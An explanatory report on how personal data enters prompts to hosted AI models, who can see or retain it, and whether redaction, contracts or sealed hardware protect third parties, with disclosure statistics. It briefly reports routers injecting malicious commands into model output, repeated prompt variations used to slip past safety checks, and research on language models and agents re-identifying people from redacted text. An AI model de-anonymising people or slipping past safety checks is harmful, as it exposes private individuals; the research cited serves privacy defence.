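# Personal data in prompts sent to hosted AI models: how it gets there, who keeps it, and whether redaction helps

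## What happens to a prompt after it is sent

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to an AI language model to get an answer. The best-known models, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are hosted models, which run on servers owned by their developer or a cloud company. The user's text travels to those servers over the network. It often contains personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. The American term PII (personally identifiable information) usually covers less.

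Take an invented case. A human resources officer at a hospital types this into a chatbot:

> Please write a warm but formal letter to Dr Ruth Calloway (born 14 March 1979, phone 01632 960741) about her sick leave after cancer treatment. She is the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere, so we need to ask when she hopes to come back.

What happens to the prompt affects both the officer and Dr Calloway, the third party he is writing about. The officer holds the account, so the provider can connect the prompt to his email address and earlier chats. Dr Calloway probably does not know that the exchange took place, and she has no access to the settings page where the officer could opt out of training or delete the chat. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases where one person's disclosures expose another. The term is older than chatbots and appears in work on social networks;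 *IDP-Bench* (2026) applies it in a test for language models. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday cases from office software: résumés that list references, case notes that mention relatives, and email threads that copy in colleagues.

Some protections that providers describe help the officer more than Dr Calloway. Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID before anyone reviews the chat for training, according to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Neither step hides Dr Calloway, because her name is in the text itself. Anthropic also says it uses other tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, which may or may not catch a name in a letter.

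### From the keyboard to the model

The officer's computer may send more text than he typed. Gemini uses earlier parts of a conversation as context for the next answer. Business software also builds the prompt from its own records. Microsoft says that Foundry, its service for selling access to models, can fetch material from a customer's data store, or from a web address in the prompt, and add it before the model runs. If the officer had used an HR application of this kind, it could have sent Dr Calloway's absence record along with his request.

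The connection uses TLS (transport-layer security), the encryption that also protects online banking. TLS stops an eavesdropper, such as the owner of a café's wifi, from reading the prompt in transit, but the machine that receives the prompt decrypts it. In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, the two ends are the phones of the people talking, and the company relays data it cannot read. With a hosted model, the company's server is one of the ends. An ordinary model computes its answer from the words of the prompt, so a server has to hold those words in readable form. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* accordingly promises encryption "between you and OpenAI, and between OpenAI and its service providers".

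The server that decrypts the text may belong to a company other than the provider. For example, the network company Cloudflare terminates the TLS connection for requests to OpenAI's regional addresses in the United States and Europe.

Many requests also pass through a gateway, or API router, on the way to the model. Programs send prompts to a hosted model and receive its answers through an interface called an API. A gateway offers one API for many providers and handles the keys and billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway ends the sender's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider. While the gateway handles the request, it holds the prompt, the answer and everything the model exchanges with its tools as plain text. The sender cannot tell from outside whether the answer is the one the provider sent.

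Operators differ in what they do with that access. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, says it stores prompts only if the customer opts in, except for suspected child abuse material and requests to certain models with compulsory safety retention. It keeps metadata, such as the length of each prompt, and sorts a small sample of prompts by topic without recording whose they were. Cloudflare sells a gateway that companies put in front of their own applications. The gateway's logs, described in Cloudflare's *Logging*, include prompts and responses and are on by default.

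A few operators are dishonest. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which 18 misused credentials that passed through them and nine inserted malicious commands into the model's output. These figures cover credentials and commands, so they are weak evidence of how operators treat personal data. If an operator copied letters about sick leave, the sender would have no way to detect it.

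A company can also buy access to a model from a cloud reseller, but the reseller may not be the one that handles the prompts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and says that prompts are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft also sells Claude through the same Foundry service, but says that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, does not give the makers of the models it sells access to prompts, though its own staff may read some of them. A customer who wants Claude Fable 5.2 must normally first allow AWS to store prompts and answers and to have people review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

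### Checks, logs and deletion

The model computes an answer from the text it receives. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that answering a prompt leaves no copy of it in the model. Dr Calloway's phone number, which the officer typed into a prompt, could become part of the model only through a later training run on stored chats.

Systems around the model do keep data from prompts. OpenAI may store the numbers that the model computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to a day on the machine that processed it, to avoid computing them again. The model may also send text to outside tools, such as another company's database, where that company's rules apply.

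Meanwhile, separate programs called safety classifiers score prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Microsoft does this in real time. If the scores or a longer pattern of use look suspicious, the company may pull a sample of the customer's prompts for review, first by other AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. A letter about sick leave would probably never get that far, but software would still have scanned it. Scanning also applies to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing them, with stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's automated checks evaluate each interaction under ZDR.

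Without ZDR, the provider usually stores some of the text. OpenAI describes two kinds of storage for its API. Abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to detect misuse, may hold prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. "Application state" is whatever a feature has to save to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to resume tomorrow. The sender often keeps copies as well. Yashwant and colleagues, who build such systems at a staffing company, point to application logs and the traces engineers collect for debugging. A prompt that the provider has erased can remain for years in the hospital's own monitoring system if nobody there set a retention limit.

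Deleting a chat therefore does not always erase the provider's copy. OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within weeks, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years after the user deletes it.

### Consumer, business and API accounts

The same letter meets different rules depending on the kind of account that carries it.

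A user with a consumer account deals with the provider on his own and has to find the settings himself. OpenAI may use his chats to improve its models unless he opts out. Google does so while its Keep Activity setting is on, and sends a subset of chats to human reviewers. Turning the setting off stops Google from using the chats for training, unless the user submits feedback, but Google still uses them to protect its services and the public, partly through human review. If the officer pasted his letter into a private account, the hospital has no contract that covers it and no way to delete it.

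A business account belongs to an employer, who buys a workspace for its staff. OpenAI does not train on workspace data by default. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* explains that each employee has a separate chat history and chooses what to share with colleagues. The employer may still be able to read employees' chats. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to privacy terms, OpenAI rewrote its enterprise privacy terms in May 2026, and a workspace's administrators can now view, export and delete employees' conversations. Administrators also decide how long the workspace keeps those conversations.

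Software applications send prompts to hosted models through an API. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and API customers can use zero data retention (ZDR) if OpenAI approves them. The application's developer controls these settings. A nurse or clerk who types into an HR tool may not know which company's model it uses or what that company stores.

### Who may come to see the text

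Provider staff can read some prompts. OpenAI lets authorised employees and contractors open consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users, fix faults, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Anthropic's default for consumer accounts is stricter. Its employees cannot open a conversation unless the user shares it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy, although a small number of people who work on training can also see chats from users who agreed to their use for training. Both companies warn users about sensitive material, and Anthropic specifically names health records.

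Gateways, resellers and the operators of outside tools may see the text in transit or keep it. Administrators and engineers at the sender's own organization, who are easy to overlook, may do the same. Their access could harm Dr Calloway the most, because they are the most likely to know her.

Intruders need to reach only one of these copies. Someone who steals the officer's password can read his chat history, while a break-in at a gateway or a log store could expose many customers' prompts at once. Any company that still holds a prompt may also have to produce it for a court or public authority. Google lists legal requests from government authorities among its grounds for processing Gemini chats.

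Other users can also come across a prompt, most directly through shared links. A chatbot's "share" button puts a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, and search engines have repeatedly indexed these addresses. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that shared Claude chats appeared in Google results in July 2026, some reportedly containing names and home addresses. An earlier incident exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in the same way, and xAI's chatbot Grok has had the problem too. Anthropic responded that nobody can guess these links and that users who share a chat make it public. Chats that nobody had shared stayed private. Dr Calloway's illness could have reached a search engine this way only if the officer had shared the chat, perhaps to show a colleague his draft.

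Training can also expose personal data, though less directly. If a provider trains a later model on stored chats, that model may reproduce pieces of them for a stranger. Yashwant and colleagues cite research in which personal data leaked from models this way, and Anthropic says it uses training techniques to make such output rarer.

### Identifiers, redaction and anonymisation

The officer could avoid much of this by taking out Dr Calloway's details before he sends the prompt. This is called prompt redaction, which means finding personal data in a prompt and removing or replacing it while the sender still controls the text.

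Her name and phone number are direct identifiers, since each points to her by itself. Her birth date, profession and town are quasi-identifiers. Many people were born on 14 March 1979, and there are many paediatric cardiologists, but combining such details quickly narrows the field. Her cancer treatment would seldom lead a stranger to her, but a stranger who found her by other means would learn about it.

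Redaction usually relies on a detector, software that marks the stretches of text it takes to be personal data. OpenAI has released one called Privacy Filter, which marks eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of the eight is for a job or an illness. With the name, the date and the phone number replaced, the officer's prompt would read:

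> Please write a warm but formal letter to [PERSON_1] (born [DATE_1], phone [PHONE_1]) about her sick leave after cancer treatment. She is the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere, so we need to ask when she hopes to come back.

Yashwant and colleagues use such numbered placeholders so that the model can still distinguish between several people. The sender's software stores a table of what each placeholder stands for and can restore the originals when the answer arrives, which makes this reversible pseudonymisation. The provider never receives the name, and the finished letter still opens with "Dear Dr Calloway".

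Anonymisation is the much stronger claim that no one can reasonably link the text to a person. The redacted prompt falls far short of that. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately leave towns in their redacted résumés because a town is useful to the model and does not identify anyone on its own. But this prompt also gives the doctor's specialty, so a reader who searches for a paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere finds one name and learns that she has had cancer. Working out who someone is from text without direct identifiers is called re-identification, and here it takes a minute. The officer would have protected her better by asking for a letter to "a colleague on long-term sick leave" and filling in the rest himself.

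## Four views on how to protect people named in prompts

People who work on the problem disagree about how the officer should protect Dr Calloway. Some would remove her details before the prompt leaves the hospital. Others would send the whole letter and require the provider by contract to delete it. A third group would prevent the provider from reading the letter, by running the model on the hospital's own computers or on hardware whose operator cannot see what it processes. Researchers who study re-identification mostly argue about redaction, which they think gives false assurance because the remaining words often identify the person anyway.

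### Redact before sending

The argument for redaction is that a prompt can leave copies with a gateway, with a provider and in the sender's own logs. Yashwant and colleagues point out that the sender must protect each copy and eventually delete it, under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the sender removes a name before sending the prompt, none of the copies contain it. Nobody can steal the name from a log or obtain it with a subpoena, and no later model can learn it. The sender does not have to trust the companies that handle the prompt, or even know who they are.

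Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) present *Redakto*, a redaction tool that hospitals, courts and public offices can run on their own machines. They want personal data removed from any text that enters a language model, partly because uncertainty about privacy in EU countries can slow innovation and the move from research to practical use. They also dispute that redaction makes text less useful. In their tests, software that sorted medical and legal texts into categories did about as well on redacted versions as on the originals in most cases. Details matter much less for sorting, though, than for a letter about one woman's sick leave.

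OpenAI argues that its own detector, Privacy Filter, is practical because it is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so users can redact text on their own device before sending it to a hosted model. OpenAI also argues that older tools, which look for fixed formats such as email addresses, miss personal information that only the context reveals. A language model can use the surrounding words to judge whether a name belongs to a private person or a public figure.

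In the model card, the technical document published with the model, OpenAI (2026) calls the filter a "redaction and data minimization aid" and says it does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance. Data minimisation means handling no more personal data than a task needs. OpenAI recommends using the filter as one of several layers of protection and warns that it can miss uncommon names and initials. It also asks for human review in sensitive fields, including medicine and human resources, both of which apply to the officer's letter.

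*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces real names with invented ones and checks for ten combinations of quasi-identifiers known to be risky. Its developers accept that no finite set of rules can cover every way context might identify someone. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which deals with prompts that pass through an AI agent's memory and tools, distinguishes removing an identifier from removing what a reader learns.

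So redaction guarantees protection only for the values it finds and removes, but that protection is still worth having. A thief who copied the redacted letter from a log would not get Dr Calloway's phone number or the birth date he might use to impersonate her.

### Send the whole text under contract

A contract restricts what the recipient may do with the prompt without changing the prompt itself. The model receives every detail, so the answer is no worse. The protection also does not depend on a detector finding the personal data. A promise to delete the prompt covers both the doctor's name and the phrase "the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere", which redaction left in.

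Zero data retention (ZDR) is the strictest common form of such a promise. OpenAI combines it with a commitment that its staff cannot review the customer's content, and says it lets companies with health or financial records keep promises to their own customers.

A dispute in 2026 showed what those companies want from a provider. In June, Anthropic began to require temporary storage of prompts to its most capable models, even from customers who had ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks each prompt and then discards it cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic limited access to a small group of reviewers, who could open only conversations flagged for serious harm or those a customer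 asked them to look at. It recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter.

Anthropic concedes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that many customers, especially in regulated industries, still could not accept the arrangement. In response, it let customers keep the stored prompts in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the text for signs of misuse, without an Anthropic employee needing to read it, and sends any alert to the customer. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that this option was available to enterprise customers by late November. OpenAI has been testing a similar system, in which it learns the type and severity of suspected misuse but does not see the prompt.

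Customers objected more to who did the review than to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Many of these firms have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance. Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at the bank Wells Fargo, welcomed the new division of labour: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Sharma's bank helped design the system, and Help Net Security notes that the companies consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. Their approval is good evidence of what large regulated firms will agree to, but it is little guide to the views of smaller customers or of the people whose records the firms hold.

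Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that the change affects where a compulsory copy is stored but doesn't remove it. The newsletter, which covers running AI models locally, wrote this before Anthropic announced the details, but the point still applies. The move could even create a new risk for Dr Calloway, because a copy in the hospital's account could be less exposed to strangers but more exposed to her colleagues.

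Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. It also accepts that checks on single interactions can miss serious risks. Anthropic lets eligible customers use ZDR with its Fable models for their internal applications, but only for a limited time while it introduces the new system. These arrangements are all for organisations, so none covers a letter sent from a private account.

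### Keep the provider from reading it

Some engineers and companies think that protection should not depend on a promise from someone who can read the text. Mortensen (2025), in *Introducing OpenPCC*, argues that a provider with access to prompts and user identities always has a reason to keep them, and that sooner or later a court will order it to. He cites the order that made OpenAI retain chats its users had deleted. On this view, the text is safe only if no one but the user can ever read or store it.

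Mortensen argues that companies will break their contracts, that redaction leaks, and that the hardware to run a model in-house costs too much. He adds that the best proprietary models are often not available to run in-house. Instead, he recommends OpenPCC, a technical standard that combines encryption with anonymity for the user. He was writing for Confident Security, which offers a platform based on OpenPCC, so he had a commercial interest in recommending it.

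OpenPCC belongs to a family of systems that aim to let an AI model process a prompt without the company that hosts it being able to see the text. These systems use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer that the hardware protects even from the person who runs the machine. The system must still decrypt the prompt inside the TEE before the model can use it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for large AI models.

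Several large companies now make this case themselves. Yagnik (2025) says in *Private AI Compute* that the sealed part of Google's cloud keeps users' data inaccessible even to Google. Sun and Guzzo (2026), two TikTok employees, accept in *Private AI* that a provider may see prompts in some cases, but say people expect something like end-to-end encryption for highly sensitive data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes an OpenAI statement about making private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI.

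Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer on sealed hardware. His main worry is how providers could use prompts in their ordinary business. People tell chatbots their thoughts and fears, and he expects companies to use that knowledge to sell them things. heise online's *Confer* reports that he likens this to a third party paying a therapist to persuade the patient of something. Deleting logs after a month would not remove that worry, because a company can learn a lot about someone in that time.

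Sealed hardware requires users to trust other companies instead. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford group that built such a system, says its users must trust the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD. The group's demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's cloud, because part of the software there could not be inspected. Users may also have few models to choose from. When Confer launched, heise online could not determine which model it used.

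Sealing also makes it harder to police misuse, because a company's staff cannot open a suspicious chat to investigate it. Automated checks could still run inside the sealed area, but someone has to decide what those checks may report and to whom. Marlinspike has since announced that he will bring Confer's technology to Meta's AI assistant. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown" in response.

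The hospital could keep text from a provider in two simpler ways. It could run a model on its own computers, but it would need equipment and would often get a weaker model. Yagnik's reason for building a sealed cloud is that some tasks need more computing power than a phone has. Or the hospital could forbid staff to put personal data into outside tools. *Zero, with an asterisk*, an article on a little-known website, reports that Microsoft told employees not to use Claude Fable 5 for work the day after its launch, when Anthropic's storage rule was new. This is weak evidence of how common such bans are. A ban also works only if staff obey it rather than turn to private accounts.

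### Judge the text by whether it still identifies someone

Re-identification researchers object to builders' usual measure of success, recall, which is the share of the personal data in a text that a detector finds. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that recall gives every item the same weight. A tool that removes someone's gender but misses their date of birth scores the same as one that does the reverse, though the date of birth narrows the search far more. Rare values and unusual combinations also make people easier to identify. For example, a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one.

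In the extreme case of Dr Calloway's letter, the detector caught every value it was meant to catch, but a web search still found her.

Krčo and colleagues would replace the recall score with an attack. They give the redacted text to a language model and ask it to work out the missing facts. If the model recovers a direct identifier, such as a phone number, they count the person as re-identified. If it recovers only indirect details, they use US census data to estimate the chance that those details identify the right person, and count any chance above one in five as a failure. They consider this closer than recall to the GDPR's standard, which is whether someone could reasonably be expected to identify the person, directly or indirectly.

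Language models have made such attacks easier. *RedacBench* (2026) notes that extracting personal information used to take specialist skill or access to certain databases, while a model can now infer someone's profession or health from text with no explicit identifiers. *AgentDoxx* (2026) examines AI agents that search the web to put a name to anonymised text. It also cites work by Ko and colleagues in which a model revealed identities during ordinary analysis without being asked to find them.

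Better detectors would not fully solve this. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) identifies the difficulty as deciding which contextual details can safely stay, because the revealing details are often the useful ones. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives the example of a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. If the user wants advice about that conflict of interest, deleting or rephrasing words cannot hide the relationship without also removing what the user is asking about.

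The sender can also be identifiable, even when a service passes prompts to a provider without the user's name or internet address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found that a provider could sometimes match such prompts to a known user's earlier conversations, even after software had rewritten the prompts. This attack would expose the hospital officer, whereas Dr Calloway is already named in the letter.

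None of these researchers recommends that people stop redacting. Krčo and colleagues found that the tools lower the risk on average, and that one method lowers it sharply when given the exact details to hide. *RedacBench* calls redaction practical and widely used, but reports concern about a "false sense of privacy". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces its own anonymiser.

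A defender of redaction can reply that much of this work applies better to published data than to private prompts. If anyone can download a set of interview transcripts, one determined stranger can expose a participant. A prompt normally reaches only a handful of companies, whose staff may have no interest in Dr Calloway. Laboratory attacks measure what a reader could find out, but not how likely a reader is to try. The reply is fair as long as the prompt stays with those companies, but if it leaks, anyone could attempt the attack.

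### Where the views are compatible

People combine these approaches. OpenAI publishes a redaction tool, sells ZDR and has described a sealed service. Anthropic has published a prompt that makes a model remove personal data, limits retention for business customers and has studied sealed hardware. Redaction reduces what an intruder would find in a provider's logs, and a contract covers the context that redaction leaves in place. Local models can also help with redaction. *BodhiPromptShield* describes a system called PAPILLON that puts a local model in front of a stronger remote one, so that only a cleaned prompt leaves the user's control.

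*LLM-Redactor* concludes that when context re-identifies the person, the sender can keep the text away from the cloud, use sealed hardware, or accept the remaining risk with informed consent. The last option is awkward in the hospital's case. The officer can consent to a risk to himself, but the letter describes Dr Calloway's illness, and nobody has asked for her consent.

The approaches clash when an organisation treats one as a reason to skip another. If the hospital decides that its redacted prompts are anonymous, it may see no need for a strict contract or for deleting its own logs. Providers face a different conflict, between sealing prompts and keeping enough access to catch misuse. Much of the remaining disagreement turns on six questions:

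1. What do people and software send? Detectors have a better chance with names and numbers in standard formats than with case histories or whole documents.

2. How much do detectors miss, and how much does redaction harm the answer? Supporters need both costs to be low on realistic text, and a tool can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other.

3. Can someone still identify the person from what remains? The re-identification researchers' case depends on how often this happens outside extreme examples like Dr Calloway's.

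4. What do providers keep, and who has gained access to it? Contracts look strong if exceptions are narrow and breaches rare. Mortensen expects neither to last.

5. Are local models and sealed hardware good enough, and cheap enough, for everyday work? If they are, there is less reason to accept the weaknesses of redaction and contracts.

6. What does the law accept? A regulator may treat redacted text as personal data, and may hold the sender responsible even when the provider has promised to delete it.

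## How much personal data is sent, and by what routes

Estimates of how much personal data people send to hosted models vary widely. Researchers who studied ChatGPT histories donated by users found personal data in about a third of conversations in one sample, and health information in about a fifth of those in another. Security companies that monitor employees' prompts report sensitive material in between under 3% and almost 40% of what they count, though much of this material is source code and contracts rather than information about people. Researchers know far less about prompts that software assembles automatically.

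### Ways into a prompt

Many people deliberately include details about themselves in prompts to get better answers. For example, a man with a rash might describe it to a chatbot, add his age and the tablets he takes, and ask what it could be.

People also paste in text about others. The hospital officer typed Dr Calloway's details, but he could have pasted in a whole email thread and asked for a polite reply. The prompt would then have contained the names, phone numbers and remarks of everyone in the thread, including those in messages he had never read.

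The best-known case of careless pasting involved company secrets more than personal data. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and another employee submitted a record of an internal meeting to get minutes. Samsung then banned such tools from company devices. Even specialists still make this mistake. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* cites news reports from early 2026 that an official had put internal documents of the US government's cybersecurity agency into a public AI tool.

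Uploading a file often sends far more data than the question requires. A manager who wants a chart of overtime by department may attach the payroll spreadsheet. The chart requires two columns, but the model also receives every employee's name, salary and bank details.

Applications build prompts from stored records. When a customer asks an online shop's assistant where her parcel is, the software may look up her account and add her name, address and past orders to the prompt. Familiar office programs now contain AI features too. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) lists client emails that staff edited in the writing tools Grammarly and QuillBot, and client data in documents they made with the design tool Canva.

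In an AI agent, a model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) gives the examples of booking a flight, buying something online and emailing a file to a colleague. The agent needs payment details, email passwords and personal information for these tasks, and it fetches them by calling tools. What a tool returns normally goes into the next prompt. The user who set the task did not choose each file or record that the agent read.

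A chatbot's memory can also carry personal data between conversations, because the system saves facts from one chat and adds them to later ones. If a user mentions his depression in March, the system may include it in a prompt in June, when he only wants help with a job application.

### What people tell ChatGPT

Much of the best public evidence on consumer chats comes from people who donate their own chat histories. The GDPR lets individuals ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT data and donate it to a collection called InVivoGPT. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

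GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the users' messages and flagged personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes names and contact details but also income, religion and health. GPT-4o found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. On a sample of 262 turns that people had also labelled, GPT-4o was right 79% of the time, so the true shares could be noticeably higher or lower.

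Disclosure depended heavily on the topic. GPT-4o flagged personal data in 51% of conversations about health, and in more than half of those in which people looked for jobs or drafted emails. Job applications and emails are routine, and hard to write without naming someone or describing their background.

Disclosure also became more common. Between 60% and 70% of participants revealed something personal in their chats early in the data, which starts in January 2023, and the share later passed 90%. Karnam and colleagues see this as a possible sign of growing trust. Heavier use could explain part of the increase, since people who send more messages have more chances to reveal something.

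The donors wrote most of these messages long before they knew researchers would read them, so the chats are more natural than those from a service that tells users it is recording. But people with embarrassing chat histories may have been less willing to donate them.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked only for health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3, a model they could run offline, which flagged 21.31% of the conversations.

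The threshold for flagging a conversation was low, because the researchers told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user explicitly asked on someone else's behalf. A pharmacy student's question about a drug could therefore count as a disclosure about the student. In roughly 40% of the flagged conversations, the main item was an age, gender or job that the user gave as context for a health or fitness question. Diet, exercise or sleep was the main item in about another quarter. Only about 7% of all conversations were rated moderate risk or higher, for example because the user described active symptoms, named a hospital or disclosed a stigmatised condition such as HIV.

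Direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers, appeared in 632 conversations, or about one in 280. This is probably a serious undercount. The category was meant to include full names linked to an illness, but the researchers' software had already replaced names and phone numbers with placeholders to protect the donors.

### What employees send

Most workplace figures come from companies that sell tools to prevent leaks. These companies have a commercial reason to make the problem look large, but they also see traffic that independent researchers rarely can.

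Harmonic Security sells a browser extension that monitors employees' use of AI. Between April and June 2025, the company found sensitive content in 4.37% of a million prompts and about 22% of 20,000 uploaded files. Harmonic acknowledges that its customers may be more careful about security than most firms. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* notes that exposure elsewhere could therefore be higher. The extension does not cover phone apps or direct API traffic, so the figures leave out most prompts that applications build from customer records.

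Harmonic Security's figure for sensitive data in AI prompts has changed a lot. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reported that 8.5% of prompts from 2024 were sensitive, based on tens of thousands of prompts. Harmonic's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) reports 579,113 sensitive items in 22.5 million prompts and uploads, or about 2.6%, for all of 2025.

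This doesn't show that employees became three times as careful, because the 2025 total covers 665 tools, and more than a quarter of the prompts went to translation and design tools, where Harmonic rarely found anything sensitive. The sensitive share of files, by contrast, rose to 26% between July and September 2025, according to Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* (2025).

In that quarterly report, Harmonic classed only 18% of the sensitive items as personal, with PII making up 15% and customer data 3%. Business and legal content made up 57%, and technical data, such as proprietary code and passwords, made up 25%. If the same 18% applied to the prompts flagged in the spring, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would have contained PII or customer data. That estimate is rough and probably too low, because Harmonic counts legal drafts and dispute files as business content even though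 they usually name people.

More recent data show a similar mix, at least for China-based AI tools. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) covers 79 organisations in the first half of 2026 and lists 979 items of general PII, compared with 4,555 items relating to mergers and acquisitions and 4,352 of source code.

Most of the personal data that Harmonic found was in files. In its spring 2025 data, files accounted for 14% of all exposures but 75% of leaked customer profiles, 69% of employee PII and 80% of stored credit card details. More than half of the uploads were PDFs. The *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report* from LayerX, another security vendor, found PII or payment card data in 40% of files that employees uploaded to AI tools. An organisation that checks only typed text would miss the documents most likely to contain its customers'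 details.

Employees also send a lot of this text outside their employer's contracts. Akamai, which has bought LayerX and uses its data, reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations run through personal accounts.

### Why the percentages differ

Estimates from two other vendors differ widely. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of workplace AI conversations containing sensitive data at more than 6%, while Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) puts the share of "interactions" containing it at 39.7%.

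| Source | Whose text | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 regular ChatGPT users in the US and Europe | Any personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns |
| Zaman and Hoque | 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | Health information | 21% of conversations |
| Harmonic Security, spring 2025 | Employees of its customers | Sensitive content, including code and contracts | 4.4% of prompts, 22% of files |
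| LayerX, 2026 | Employees at firms it monitors | Sensitive data | More than 6% of conversations |
| Cyberhaven | Employees at 222 companies | Sensitive corporate data | 39.7% of interactions |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Harmonic counts a sales forecast that names nobody as sensitive, but it isn't personal data. A user who mentions that his sister lives in Lyon has disclosed personal data under the GDPR, but a tool designed to protect company secrets is unlikely to flag it. The contrast is clearest for health, which comes up in a fifth of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied, while health records make up well under 1% of the sensitive items in Harmonic's breakdown. People presumably discuss their symptoms more at home than at work, but the two counts also cover different things.

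The unit of counting matters almost as much. If one message in a five-message conversation contains a name, the rate is 100% when a study counts conversations and 20% when it counts messages. Akamai says workplace conversations average about five prompts, so LayerX's 6% of conversations could mean little more than 1% of prompts if each of those conversations has only one sensitive prompt. Cyberhaven bases its report on "data movements", which can't be converted into prompts.

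Surveys produce even larger numbers because they count people, so someone who shared data once counts the same as someone who does it every day. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the training company CybSafe. In it, 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

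Samples differ too, even within one study. Zaman and Hoque's model rated about a third of the Brazilian conversations as containing health information, compared with less than a fifth in the other three countries. They suggest that long waits in Brazil's public health system lead people to ask a chatbot instead. A figure from American office workers is therefore a poor guide to patients elsewhere.

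The donated chats are a better guide to how often people send personal data, because the researchers set out to count it and published their definitions. The vendors' figures are more useful for showing that, at work, personal data is concentrated in files.

### What agents and memory features add

Researchers have begun to measure how much text agents send, but usually not how much of it is personal. The most direct comparison is *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which tested nine models on 100 questions about invented people's health-tracker records. In one set-up, the prompt contained the person's entire 45-day record. In another, a program called a broker worked out the answer from the record and gave the model only a short summary.

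The full export sent the model 12.5 times as much of the record. A user asking only how she slept last night would also send weeks of heart-rate readings, workouts and weigh-ins. The paper calls this over-exposure and treats it as a harm in itself, whether or not the model later reveals the data to someone else.

Kodathala and colleagues built the broker and chose the length of the export, which affects the ratio. The broker improved accuracy on their own questions, but on an existing set of health questions it got 50% of the answerable ones right, compared with 56% for models given all the data.

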